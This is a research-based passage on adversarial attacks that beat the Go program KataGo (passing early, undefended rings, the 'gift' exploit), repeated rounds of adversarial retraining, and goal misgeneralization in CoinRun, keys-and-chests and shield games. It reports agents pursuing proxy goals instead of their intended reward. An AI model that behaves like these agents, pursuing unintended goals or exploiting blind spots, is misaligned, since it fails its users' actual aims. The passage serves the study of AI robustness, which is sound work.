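KataGo trains by playing against itself with search. Its network's policy output learns to imitate the moves the search chose, and the value output learns to predict who won. Better outputs make the search stronger, which gives the network better moves to imitate. The network that Wang and colleagues attacked had learned from about 57 million games. They estimate that it plays like a weak professional without search and surpasses the best humans at about 128 search visits per move.

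### Training an opponent for one network

Wang and colleagues froze this network and trained an adversary against it, as Gleave and colleagues had done with the robots. They gave their adversary more access: it could run KataGo's network on any position, though it could not read the weights. Anyone who downloads a Go program has at least that much access.

The adversary learns much as KataGo does, but with a much smaller network and its own form of tree search. An ordinary search assumes that the opponent would play as the searcher would, which is a poor assumption when the opponent is a different program. So at KataGo's turns in the tree, the adversary draws the move from KataGo's policy output, which models KataGo playing without search. Another version uses more compute to run KataGo's full search at each of those turns.

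A newly initialized network loses nearly every game to a strong player, so it has little to learn from. The adversary therefore trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo. Each time its win rate passed a threshold, it moved on to a stronger version, and later to opponents that searched with more visits. It also learned to predict details such as who would own each point at the end of the game, which let it learn even from games it lost.

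Wang and colleagues looked for an adversary that beats KataGo but loses to weak human players, even though KataGo beats strong ones. They wanted this pattern because an attacker that had simply become better at Go than KataGo would be little evidence of blind spots.

Around the same time, Timbers and colleagues (2022) attacked a copy of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program whose training method KataGo follows. According to Wang and colleagues, the Timbers method also trained an AlphaZero-style player that used the opponent's policy in its search, and this player won 90% of games against AlphaZero without search and 65% at 800 visits. Timbers and colleagues wanted to estimate exploitability, which is how much more often the best possible opponent beats a player than it would beat optimal play. An opponent can win at most half its games against optimal play if each side plays Black half the time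 and ties are impossible, so a 65% win rate shows an exploitability of at least 15 percentage points, out of a maximum of 50. Nobody outside DeepMind can test that copy of AlphaZero, and Wang and colleagues could only estimate that its strength at 800 visits was somewhere between that of the world's top 300 players and slightly above all of them.

### Passing with a large lead

The first adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. Training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary walls off one corner, leaves the rest of the board to KataGo and scatters a few weak stones there. When KataGo passes, the adversary passes too, which ends the game, and the adversary wins on score.

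An invented example shows why KataGo loses. The adversary plays Black and has 30 stones enclosing 50 empty points in the corner, plus 12 stones scattered elsewhere. White has 42 stones, and the other 227 points are empty. Two human players would remove the 12 scattered stones, and White would win by 287.5 points to 80. The computer scoring the game leaves them on the board, so the 227 empty points touch stones of both colours and count for neither player. Black therefore wins by 92 points to 48.5.

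Wang and colleagues looked more closely at 250 games. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of them, and played on to win the other three. After its last move in each game, its value output gave it a more than 99.5% chance of winning. On average, it predicted a win by about 135 points but was one move away from losing by about 86. The adversary's much smaller network predicted its own winning rate almost exactly, so a network can learn to judge these positions. Wang and colleagues conjecture that KataGo's network had not learned to do so because the positions are so unlike those it met in self-play.

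A patched version of KataGo could not pass until it had no legal moves left outside completely secure territory. The adversary lost every game against this version, which confirms that KataGo had been losing because it passed early.

A little search has nearly the same effect. At 8 visits per move the adversary won 15% of games, or 88% if it used the more compute-intensive search that models KataGo's own. At 16 visits even that version won only 8%, and from 32 visits upwards the attack failed. Search helps because it examines the opponent's replies to a pass. Suppose the value output gives 0.995 to the position after KataGo's pass. If the next visit tries a pass by the opponent, the game ends and is scored as a loss, worth 0, so the average for passing drops to about 0.50. The simulated opponent favours whatever is worst for KataGo, so later visits return to the same reply, and after four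 visits the average is about 0.25. The search may try other replies first, which is presumably why it sometimes needs more than a few visits.

Some of KataGo's networks lose this way even without a trained adversary. A version from about a quarter of the way through training, playing without search, lost all its games to a program that made random legal moves, whereas the runner in the robot experiments almost never lost to an opponent that moved at random. With the passing rule added, the same KataGo network did not lose to the random player, so its problem was probably passing early rather than a general inability to handle random moves.

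### The dispute over the rules

Many Go players thought KataGo had done nothing wrong. In an online discussion of the attack, *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, several commenters pointed out that KataGo is far ahead in these games under the rules people use. One argued that KataGo's developers had built it for human users, who would find capturing every dead stone tiresome, and that it had learned to play as they want. On this reading, KataGo's goal is a win that people would recognize, and passing achieves it. The episode would then be at most a mild and rather welcome case of goal misgeneralization, since its trainers scored it on something slightly different.

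On the other reading, KataGo's goal, if it has one, is to win under the rules in force, and the pass is a blunder. One of the researchers defended this view in the discussion. KataGo trains under many sets of rules, and its network receives the current set as an input. The set used in the attack was the most common in training, although Wu put its share of the games at only a few per cent, or perhaps 10 or 20 per cent including close variants. KataGo has an option that makes it pass early to please human opponents, but Wang and colleagues had switched it off.

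The critics' remaining technical objection was that KataGo's version of the Tromp-Taylor rules removes dead stones in some cases, and KataGo might have learned to rely on that. But the exception covers only stones inside territory whose walls the opponent could never capture, even if the owner passed for the rest of the game, and KataGo's walls in these games did not meet that condition. A Go player who had first called the result an artefact of the scoring worked through the definition and withdrew the objection, concluding that self-play had left a surprising weakness.

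Another commenter accepted all this but saw no fault in KataGo, comparing it to a driver on a road strewn with lifelike dummies of children and a very few real children. An alert driver would notice and check, but a tired one relying on instinct would eventually hit a child. In this comparison, the policy output is KataGo's instinct. It suggests moves for the search to examine, and training it to spot such rare traps would use up capacity it needs for ordinary play. The project's own page, *Pass attack*, also concedes that the high estimate was right "in a way", because KataGo could easily have captured most of the scattered stones if it had played on.

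The value estimate is the best evidence against the first reading. KataGo's value output was trained to predict the result as the program scores it, with the rules supplied as an input. A network that understood the scoring but preferred a win by human standards should have estimated almost no chance of winning after the pass, but KataGo estimated more than 99.5%. The search is also evidence against that reading, because it steers KataGo away from the pass once it has counted the points. Neither result shows why the policy output favours passing. It may do so because the network judges the game already won, or because passing on a board that looks finished has usually done no harm in self-play.

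"Winning" only approximately describes what KataGo's search maximizes. According to one commenter in the discussion, it maximizes the chance of winning plus a small amount for the margin, and so avoids the slack moves that earlier programs made once they were safely ahead. Someone suggested that giving the margin more weight would have prevented the loss. The commenter disagreed, because a player that already counts the scattered stones as dead expects no extra points from capturing them.

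### A ring that KataGo leaves undefended

After blocking the first attack, Wang and colleagues trained a new adversary against the patched KataGo, which learned to capture circular groups of stones. This training took longer and used about 14% of the computing power that had gone into KataGo, but a version from roughly halfway through already won 94% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

An expert player on the team described a typical game. The adversary plays poor moves from the start, and KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning passes 90% before the tenth move. At move 20 the adversary begins a small, square clump of stones in one quarter of the board, which any strong player would consider dead. KataGo surrounds the clump with a loop of its own stones. From move 74 the adversary slowly builds a second wall outside the loop. KataGo has more than a hundred moves in which to connect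 the loop to safety or break out, and the expert thought that someone who had played for only a few months might have found a way. KataGo keeps playing elsewhere until move 189, when it loses its last chance to save the loop and therefore loses the game.

The page *Cyclic attack* collects sample games at several levels of search. Against KataGo without the passing rule, the adversary won as follows:

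| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The adversary won 95.7% of games against the patched version at 4,096 visits, so the patch did not cause the weakness. At 10 million visits, only 50 games were played, so the true win rate could be anywhere from just under 60% to just over 80%. But at that setting KataGo needs more than an hour per move on a good home computer, and no human could expect to beat it. Calculated as for AlphaZero, KataGo's exploitability is at least 47 points at 4,096 visits and about 22 at 10 million.

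The ring adversary is a bad Go player. According to *Human games*, Tony Wang, a novice and one of the researchers, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another, and beat the passing adversary by more than 250. The team also let the public play the ring adversary on the Go server KGS, where it had a beginner's rating after more than 2,300 games. It modelled its human opponents as copies of KataGo, which probably hurt its results, but the team doubt that a better model would have made much difference.

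Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then used its method without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot that other people ran on KGS, then the strongest bot on the server. In the fifteenth he captured the ring as usual, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, a handicap that would make a professional practically certain to beat anyone. Pelrine had learned the general fact that KataGo does not defend rings. A person could hardly learn the method from game records if it depended on one exact sequence of moves or an invisible quirk in the pattern of stones.

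### What the value estimate misses

In the games it loses, KataGo's estimate of its winning chances stays above 99% for most of the game. The estimate often collapses only one move before the adversary captures the ring, sometimes after swinging wildly. The adversary's estimate changes more slowly and is less extreme.

The error in the 99% estimate changes during the game. Until the last chance to save the ring, KataGo is winning, since good play from there would win. But the value output has learned to predict the results of games between copies of KataGo, and a copy would probably not attack the ring. For much of the game, then, the error is in predicting how the two players will play, and only after the last chance has passed is the position itself misjudged. In a sample of 25 games that the adversary won against KataGo at lower search, the capture came on average about six moves after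 the last chance to prevent it, and in 25 games at 10 million visits it came about eight moves after. For much of that stretch, KataGo's estimate usually still gives it an almost certain win in a lost game.

To find out what the network responds to, Wang and colleagues made pairs of positions that differ by one or two stones. In one pair, changing the colour of a single stone breaks the ring. This changes the score by at most a point and doesn't change which groups are in danger or the best next move, but many versions of KataGo evaluate the two positions very differently.

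The researchers compared the network's activations on the two boards, layer by layer. At layer 25, the activations were very similar. At layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels (grids with one number for each point on the board) differed sharply over the whole board. The same channels stood out in a position built by hand, and more faintly in one where the ring was safe anyway. They did not stand out when the rings on both boards were already broken, so they respond to the closed loop rather than the moved stone itself. The channels also changed in a version of KataGo that its developers had trained further on ring positions.

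None of this shows that layer 26 causes the mistake. When the researchers compared the original network with the one trained further on rings, the differences were already growing at around layer 21. They say the channels at layer 26 may only be where an earlier fault becomes most visible. They also didn't alter those channels to see whether KataGo would then judge the ring correctly, which would be the natural way to test for a cause.

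### Wu's hypothesis about rings

KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer mostly combines information from neighbouring points, and information about a distant part of a group has to pass from point to point through many layers. Wu's explanation, which remains a hypothesis, is that the network estimates a group's safety by passing counts of liberties along the group in this way, without tracking which ones it has already counted.

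Counting liberties stone by stone works on a chain with two ends, because the count stops when it reaches an end. A ring has no end, so the count can keep going around and include the same liberties again. For a ring of twelve stones with four liberties, the count is correct at 4 after one lap, but it reaches 8 after two laps and 12 after three. The network rates a group with that many liberties as very safe. Large rings are so rare in normal games that training would hardly ever have penalized the error.

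The paired positions fit this account well, because breaking the loop changes the evaluation even when it makes no difference to the game. But KataGo doesn't rely on its network alone to count liberties. Wu added a hand-written routine that supplies counts as part of the input, to fix earlier blunders with large groups. If Wu is right about rings, the network must be misjudging something these counts don't settle, perhaps what will happen to a group several moves later. Nobody has yet found the supposed counting procedure inside the network.

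Other Go programs have the same weakness. The adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two superhuman programs that also learned by self-play. It had never trained against either, and its search still modeled its opponent as KataGo. A beginner would expect to win no games against these programs. People have since used the ring method to beat both, as well as two others, FineArt and Sai. Pelrine's wins include a game against Leela Zero at 100,000 visits and six of nine at 4,096.

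Go programs that different teams trained separately fail on the same shape, the circular group. This bears on the suspicion that collapse is arbitrary extrapolation, because it shows that the failure is not an accident of one training run. It could still come from the kind of network and training that these programs share. Other weaknesses seem specific to one network. For example, as the passing adversary trained against the latest KataGo, its win rate against an older version fell to about 22%.

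The flaw has been hard to remove. KataGo's developers began training it on positions with circular groups in December 2022, but in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) could still train adversaries that captured KataGo's circular groups.

### A fixed objective with a false estimate

In every game that KataGo loses with search switched on, the search ranks moves by estimated winning chances, using the same formula at move 189 as at move 1. The error is in the estimate V̄, which is far too high when a ring is in danger. A player who wanted to win and was sure the ring was safe would also leave it alone and take points elsewhere. This counts against the first premise of the argument from collapse, because KataGo's objective is fixed in its program and it loses to beginners' moves because its estimates are wrong.

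If that diagnosis is right, better estimates should lead to better moves. KataGo does lose less often with more search, but this could be because it forms fewer circular groups, rather than because it judges them better. To separate the two explanations, Wang and colleagues took ten positions from lost games, each at KataGo's last chance to win, and had it choose a move at different levels of search. At the original 1,600 visits, it chose wrongly in all ten. It found a winning move in two of them at 5,000 visits, five at 50,000 and eight at 500,000. So the same network with the same objective finds the winning move once it searches far enough ahead to correct the estimate.

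More search does not always correct the mistake. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits, it still chose a losing move after a billion. The opponent's next move refutes an early pass, but a circular group may not be captured until eight moves later, and until then the search has to rely on value estimates that contain the same mistake. The adversary trained against deeper search also set traps that took longer to complete.

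The passing rule clearly caused another collapse. In some positions, both players leave a corner untouched because whoever plays there first loses stones. In one such game, KataGo at 128 visits passes and wins by 8.5 points, while the patched version, which may not pass, plays into the corner and loses by 25.5. Another adversary learned to set up such positions repeatedly. The two versions of KataGo have the same network and search and differ only in whether they can make the winning move, a pass, so the loss does not suggest that the patch deprived KataGo of a goal.

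But these cases are weak evidence about whether training by itself gives networks goals. Wu wrote the search to prefer moves with high estimated winning chances, and he also wrote the routine that counts the points at the end. If someone replaced each estimate V with 1 − V and reversed the final results, the same program would play to lose without any retraining. The objective of KataGo's search is therefore not a mesa-objective in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. KataGo as a whole program does have a latent goal by construction, so it is still a sound counterexample to the claim that agents with stable goals don't collapse.

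The games without search bear on that more directly, but they are harder to interpret. In those games the policy output chooses the move without using the value output, so KataGo's 99.5% estimate of its chances did not cause it to pass. The two outputs share most of the network, though, so a single misreading of the board could have caused both the estimate and the pass. The network might represent the game as won and pass for that reason, which would be something like a goal with a false belief. Or it might have learned separately to give boards of this kind high estimates and to pass on them. The policy output was trained only to imitate the search's choices, and a network can copy the choices of a system that pursues wins without adopting its criterion for making them. To tell these explanations apart, one could alter whatever inside the network represents the ring as safe and see whether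 the policy output then begins to defend it.

Surviving an attack is no clearer evidence of a goal than collapsing under one. For a time during training, the second adversary attacked large groups that were short of liberties, whether or not they formed rings. It did well against the latest KataGo without search but increasingly badly against a small, early version. The early version made more defensive moves when it was ahead, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save the group. The team's expert did not think it was better at detecting the danger than the latest version.

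## Retraining KataGo against its attackers

If KataGo loses its rings because of one false belief about circular groups, and its knowledge of Go is otherwise coherent, retraining might correct that belief. Once it learns that an opponent can capture rings, it should defend those of every size and shape. If its knowledge consists of separate responses to separate patterns, training on some rings should leave it weak against others. The retrained robot runner also lost to new attackers, but they tripped it instead of confusing it, so that case doesn't help decide between these explanations.

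People who defend KataGo as an agent with a goal and a mistaken belief need it to have both. The fixed objective of its search supports the claim that it has a goal. Retraining can show whether the network has anything as general as a belief about rings.

*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* reports three attempts to fix Go programs' vulnerability to adversarial attacks. By its standard, an attempt fails if a person of ordinary skill, taking over for some moves without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally do much better than the program. The word "intentionally" excludes beginners who rush to capture stones that are already dead and happen to remove a danger they hadn't noticed. All three attempts failed, since an amateur can defend against the attacks virtually every time.

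### Training on ring positions

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using hand-written positions based on the ring attack to start 0.08% of its self-play games. The share grew to a few tenths of a per cent as online players found other kinds of ring. KataGo plays both sides from these positions, so it can now lose a training game by neglecting a ring.

The original adversary never beat the resulting December 2023 network. Tseng and colleagues then trained the adversary further against this network, using 8% as much computing as the defence had, and its win rate rose to 92%. It still attacked rings of stones, but it nearly always built the same shape inside them. It won less often when KataGo searched more, and the researchers suspect that the defence had reduced the number of ways to attack.

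In February 2024, KataGo's developers added positions from this attack and from another, the gift attack described below. Tseng and colleagues responded with a third adversary, which builds a larger, oblong ring. The adversaries' win rates before and after the additions were as follows:

| Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Against the December 2023 network | Against the May 2024 network |
|---|---|---|---|
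| Ring with a fixed inner shape | 4,096 | 65% | 3% |
| Gift | 512 | 91% | 0% |
| Large ring | 65,536 | 35% | 56% |

The large-ring adversary trained against the May 2024 network but also beat older ones. The weakness therefore existed before the additions, which stopped two other attacks but not this one.

One result suggests that what KataGo learns about rings in one attack helps it against others. After the developers added positions from the fixed-shape attack to the training, that attack stopped working sooner than the original one, which took several hundred million training steps to decline. A network that had already learned something general about rings would learn the next case faster. But KataGo's network also had a different design by then, which might explain the difference.

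Games played after the retraining show partial defences. *Positional adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, describes how Pelrine beat the December 2023 network at 512 visits after more than 20 failed attempts. At move 277 he threatened to cut off a tail of stones attached to the ring. KataGo avoided the mistake of connecting the tail, which would have doomed the whole ring. After Pelrine captured the tail, KataGo could still have saved the ring and kept a considerable lead by capturing some of the stones inside it, but it played elsewhere and lost the ring.

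In another game, at 4,096 visits, KataGo gave its ring an eye, an enclosed empty point that makes a group harder to capture, even though points remained to be won elsewhere. It then let Pelrine surround the ring. In both games, KataGo seems to have been trying to save a group whose danger it had only partly detected. An agent that aims to win but has incomplete knowledge would play this way, but so would one that had learned a few defensive habits.

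### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues then tried a more systematic repair on the 2022 network that Wang and colleagues had attacked. They trained it against the ring adversary, trained the adversary against the improved network, and repeated this for nine rounds, ending with an attack. In each round of defence, the network played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. It therefore met rings far more often than KataGo does in its main training run.

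Each defence worked against the attack it was meant for. At 256 visits, the network soon beat the latest adversary in more than 95% of games, and it could still defend against earlier ones. Its win rate rarely reached 100%, though, even against an opponent that plays badly.

Each new adversary used a different variation on the ring. The second-round adversary built a very large group inside the ring, while those in the middle rounds built a small one. The ninth-round adversary built a small diamond, which KataGo surrounded with a square. This last adversary was trained with 26% of the compute used for the final network and its earlier attackers. It won 59% of games against the final network at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

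All the defensive training took the equivalent of 282 days of work by one graphics processor, and all the attacks took 5,114 days. Finding new faults therefore took about 18 times as much computing as repairing known ones.

These variations hardly matter to a human player, who can answer all of them by capturing the stones inside the ring before the opponent captures the ring. The inside stones have few liberties and cannot escape. Tseng and colleagues think that someone who knew how to beat one of these attacks would almost certainly know how to beat them all.

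The ninth adversary also won 36% of its games at 4,096 visits against KataGo's December 2023 network, which it had never played before. The two networks had trained on different sets of rings, but both remained vulnerable to the same attack.

Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary against the final network, starting from an early version of the original adversary that did not yet attack rings. It still learned to attack them, and won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. This adversary induces KataGo to build a ring that includes bamboo joints, each made of two pairs of stones separated by a one-space gap. If the opponent plays on one of the two points in the gap, the owner can normally connect the pairs by playing on the other. When the adversary threatens to split a joint, KataGo connects it instead of capturing one of several exposed enemy stones, and the adversary captures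 the entire ring on the next move. The mistake looks like a habit, since connecting a threatened joint is usually a good move.

Wu, who gave feedback on a draft of the paper, warns against reading much into the particular ring that an adversary settles on. Rings vary in size, eyes, liberties, how solidly their stones connect, and whether the group inside can live, and these features combine into an enormous number of situations. Once an adversary finds one that KataGo misplays, it has little incentive to look for others. Ordinary races between groups to capture each other are just as varied, and some remain difficult for professionals after a lifetime of study. Self-play explores those races reasonably well, but it rarely produces rings. Wu thinks too little of what the network learns from ordinary races carries over to rings, which leaves flaws in its play even in rings that people find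 simple.

His account makes the failures less surprising than the comparison with human players suggests. A network could learn that an opponent can capture a ring and still miscount a particular race, and so misjudge who will win it. But an amateur could easily answer all the attacks in the paper, so the difficulty of reading complicated races can't be the whole explanation.

### A transformer in place of the convolutional network

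Wu hypothesized that the convolutional network is to blame for the problem with rings. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program with a vision transformer instead. The transformer divides the board into two-by-two-point patches, and each layer can combine information from any patches, however far apart.

The transformer had 16 layers and trained from scratch on games against itself. At 32,768 visits, its estimated strength was close to that of the best human players. According to the project page *Vision transformer*, it won two of the three games the team commissioned against professionals. It lost the other after misplaying the "flying dagger", a complicated opening sequence in a corner of the board.

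Early versions of KataGo had the same weakness in that opening, and its developers corrected it by adding positions to the training by hand. The transformer's training did not include those positions. KataGo thus depended on fixes for specific weaknesses before anyone trained an adversary to attack rings. About 14% of its self-play games start from positions that rarely arise in ordinary self-play.

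The original ring adversary beat the transformer in 2.5% of games at 512 visits without further training. After training against the transformer, it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Including its earlier training against KataGo, the adversary had used more than four times as much compute in training as the transformer.

A test on an 11-by-11 board gives more direct evidence about rings. In a position that Black is winning, the transformer at 512 visits gave White a 79.9% chance of winning on average. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%, which was about right. With the ring intact, raising the number of visits to 2,048 lowered the estimate to 6.5%. The board is so small that difficulty combining information from distant points probably didn't cause the error, though Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would solve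 the problem.

The result is evidence against convolution as the cause, but part of Wu's explanation could still be right. A transformer might also learn to count liberties along a chain of stones without keeping track of where the count started, because that method works on nearly every group that comes up.

Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play causes the vulnerability. An agent that only plays its equal may explore too little and settle on a method of judging groups that fails on rings. The transformer became more vulnerable to the original ring adversary as it grew stronger, and so did a convolutional network that the team trained for comparison. This is consistent with the suspicion but doesn't confirm it, because both networks learned by self-play. Testing it properly would require a strong Go program trained another way, such as against a varied population of opponents. The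 paper also leaves open the possibility that the fault lies in deep learning more generally, and the team's summary, *Beyond the Board*, mentions the strategic dynamics of Go itself as another possible cause.

### Two stones for nothing

In the gift attack, which involves no ring, the adversary sets up a position where KataGo can add a stone to one of its own and leave both open to capture. KataGo plays there, and the adversary captures the two stones by placing one. KataGo would normally take that stone back, but doing so would repeat an earlier position of the whole board, which Go's superko rule forbids. The adversary can then complete a second eye for a group that should have died, which makes the group impossible to capture.

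This adversary beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 visits, after training with 6% as much computing as the network. *Positional adversarial training* describes one game in which KataGo estimates its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. KataGo first offers two stones at move 206, when losing them does no harm, and repeats the offer several times. At move 344 the same offer revives a dead group, and another at move 366 decides the game.

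The gift would seem harmless to KataGo if it wrongly expected to be able to recapture. It would then expect the gift, the capture and the recapture to restore the original position with the adversary to move, as if it had passed. But that belief gives KataGo no reason to prefer the gift to a useful move, and Tseng and colleagues note that KataGo would gain nothing from the gift even without the superko rule. A player who thought the game was won and saw no valuable moves left might still choose the gift out of indifference.

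Pelrine's attempts to copy the attack fit this explanation. He succeeded when KataGo used only one visit but failed several times at 256 and 512 visits, even though he could easily set up places for the gift. The team suspects that KataGo gives up the stones only if it sees no move elsewhere that is much better and doesn't search far enough locally to find the reply.

Wu found that the network's predictions in these positions stayed the same when he changed the superko rule. The choice of superko rule almost never affects the right move, and similar shapes occur fairly often in ordinary games where the gift is harmless. His best guess is that the network generalizes too far from those games. One could describe this as a belief that the exchange changes nothing, which would be reasonable given the positions the network has usually encountered. But the network receives the superko rule as an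 input and has trained under it, so it had the information it needed but did not apply it to this shape.

The blind spot is only two or three moves deep, which helps explain why search corrects it more easily than the ring blind spot. The adversary's win rate drops sharply above 1,024 visits. It won no games against the 2022 network or the transformer, even when they used only four visits. Wu found that older versions of KataGo also misjudge positions from the gift attack, so the adversary had probably learned to lead one particular network into a mistake that others also make.

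### Patchy knowledge and a fixed aim

The account with a single false belief predicted that training on some rings would teach KataGo to defend rings in general, but the training did not do so. A supporter of that account could reply that training never corrected the belief, and that the network may have only learned a list of exceptions to it. That would explain why each repair works and the next adversary still succeeds, but it would also mean that the network's knowledge comes in pieces that do not correct one another. The version of *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* presented at the AAAI conference in 2025 concludes that existing ways of training Go programs do not generalize from a limited number of attacks.

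Saying that KataGo "believes its ring is safe" is therefore misleading if it suggests that KataGo applies a general idea of safety to every group. Its estimates of a group's safety are accurate in the kinds of position that self-play explores, and less accurate elsewhere.

This is better evidence about KataGo's knowledge than about its aims. Someone who has memorized routes through a city without learning its layout may get lost whenever a road is closed, and may need to learn each diversion separately, but still has a destination. Retraining changed the network's estimates and the moves it proposed, while the search still chose moves by their estimated chance of winning. When the estimates improved for a type of ring, KataGo lost fewer games to the attack that used it.

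The evidence is less favourable to the idea that the network alone, without its search, has a goal. Connecting the bamboo joint and giving away two stones both look like responses to familiar shapes in the wrong circumstances. We would expect both if the network had copied the search's moves without the search's aim of winning. Retraining cannot settle whether the network has a goal, because a network with a goal but patchy knowledge would also need a separate fix for each pattern.

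### KataGo in 2026

KataGo has since changed its own type of network, and by August 2026 it had released networks based on transformers. Its release notes describe these as generally much stronger for the same amount of computation. AI Sensei, a company that sells analysis of Go games, promises fewer misreadings in complicated fights in its notice *Transformers are here better analysis for everyone*.

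Nobody appears to have published a test of these networks against ring attacks. The newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, and they did not test the larger networks that KataGo began releasing that month. Their results with their own transformer give little reason to expect the new design alone to remove the weakness. They also cite work in which a network that mixes convolution and transformer layers handled a set of ring positions better than a similar convolutional network but was still vulnerable.

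KataGo can also lose without any reported collapse, whether a lost ring or another sudden blunder. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 in Seoul with a two-stone handicap in every game. The Korea Times reports that he had studied KataGo for months, lost the first game, and won the third by 11.5 points after focusing on territory and avoiding aggressive fights. His estimated chance of winning that game never fell below 95%. By contrast, Pelrine, a much weaker player than Shin, had used the ring attack to beat a KataGo bot after giving it nine stones.

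Shin said he wasn't confident that he could consistently beat KataGo with two stones. He thought its weakness was being "too perfect", and said that "even when it is behind, it doesn't take desperate risks." A human player who badly wanted to win might set a trap and hope the opponent missed it. The way KataGo searches is a simpler explanation for its restraint than indifference to winning.

The search assumes that opponents reply as KataGo would, so it rates a trap low if KataGo would avoid it, even if a tired human might fall into it. The search also gives a small weight to the margin, which may matter more when every move seems to lose, and would favour moves that lose by less. The third game is consistent with this. Shin's handicap gave him an estimated 18.5-point lead, and KataGo reduced it by seven points but never came close to winning.

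## CoinRun agents that run past the coin

The robot runner and KataGo blundered when an opponent put them in unfamiliar situations. Other agents stay skilful in such situations but do the wrong thing. The best-known case comes from CoinRun, a two-dimensional video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and must reach a coin while dodging enemies and obstacles. CoinRun belongs to Procgen, a set of games in which a program generates each level anew, so an agent cannot do well by memorizing a few levels.

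In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 CoinRun levels for 200 million timesteps. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which ended the episode. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The researchers then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random accessible place. The agents still dodged enemies and got past obstacles, but generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

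An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes hit it by accident, so Langosco and colleagues worked out how often such an agent would touch an invisible coin. Agents trained only on levels with the coin at the end still missed it less often than this baseline predicted. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with ten random seeds and 1,000 test episodes per seed. Their agents earned almost the same reward whether the coin was visible or invisible. The two teams used different learning algorithms and networks, so the coin may have had some influence on one set of agents and almost none on the other.

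A little variety in training largely fixed the problem. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random position in just 2% of training levels, agents collected it far more reliably in the tests, and larger shares helped further. Shah and colleagues placed the coin 80%, 90% or 100% of the way through the training levels, and agents trained on these levels could find coins anywhere. Agents could therefore learn to seek the coin without much difficulty, but the original training never penalized them for ignoring it.

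### Keys, chests and shields

In CoinRun's training levels, heading right earned exactly as much reward as heading for the coin. Langosco and colleagues also tested a substitute goal that only partly coincided with the reward. In their keys-and-chests game, an agent collects keys in a maze and earns reward only by opening chests, each of which uses up one key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce and worth seeking out. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests. There, the agent routinely went out of its way to gather all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless and the delay lowered its discounted reward.

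Occasionally the agent tried to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen. It spent the rest of the episode on this and left the remaining chests unopened. This resembles the robots' collapse more than running past a coin does, because the agent no longer achieves anything. An agent that wanted keys and mistook the display for part of the maze would behave this way, but so would one that reflexively moved towards anything that looks like a key.

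Shah and colleagues found that agents in a grid game similarly kept pursuing a means to reward after it had stopped being useful. The agents gain reward by collecting apples and lose it when monsters attack. Picking up a shield earns nothing, but the shield destroys the next monster that attacks. The researchers trained some agents on 25-step episodes, in which monsters are almost always present, and then ran them for 200 steps. These agents often destroyed all the monsters, which made shields worthless, but they kept collecting shields and collected fewer apples as a result.

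Their behaviour fell somewhere between always preferring shields and preferring them only when monsters were around. A single fixed goal describes this mixture poorly, and shard theory's context-dependent motives fit it better. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced a world without monsters, and once the monsters were gone they picked up shields about as often as a randomly moving agent.

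### Two definitions of goal misgeneralization

Both teams define goals by behaviour. For Langosco and colleagues, goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent in a new environment still acts capably but appears to optimize something other than its training reward, and so earns little reward. As *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out, they do not formally define how low the reward must be. Formally, they test whether pursuit of some reward explains the agent's path better than an unoptimized rule for choosing actions does. In CoinRun, they counted a capability failure if the agent died or got stuck before reaching either the coin or the end of the level.

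Shah and colleagues also require that the agent be capable of pursuing the intended goal in the new environment. If it isn't, they call the case a capability failure, even if the agent does something else skilfully. They provisionally count an agent as capable of a task if it would need only a little tuning to do the task well, compared with the training needed to learn it from scratch. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already does the corresponding task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralization then means that the agent could pursue the intended goal but pursues another instead. This definition does not require the agent to represent a goal internally, and Langosco and colleagues likewise say that their experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimization.

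Some researchers use the term more loosely. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) applies it to an agent that learned to cross a small grid where the target was always in the top right corner and the lava always in the same place. The agent's policy is a human-readable decision tree, which shows that the agent solved this one layout without learning to look for the target. When the target or the lava moves, the agent gets stuck. This looks more like a capability failure under both definitions, because the agent isn't skilfully pursuing anything else.

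### Whether the agent notices the coin

It is unclear whether the CoinRun agents meet Shah and colleagues' requirement. Both teams trained separate agents on varied coin positions, so their results don't show how quickly an agent that ignores coins could learn to fetch them.

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let such an agent ask for help to study what it registers. Whenever its action probabilities showed too much uncertainty, a second agent trained with randomly placed coins chose the action instead. The first agent asked most often at the far right wall and rarely when it came across the coin. Help at random moments worked better than help when the agent was uncertain, perhaps because random help often came before the agent had passed the coin.

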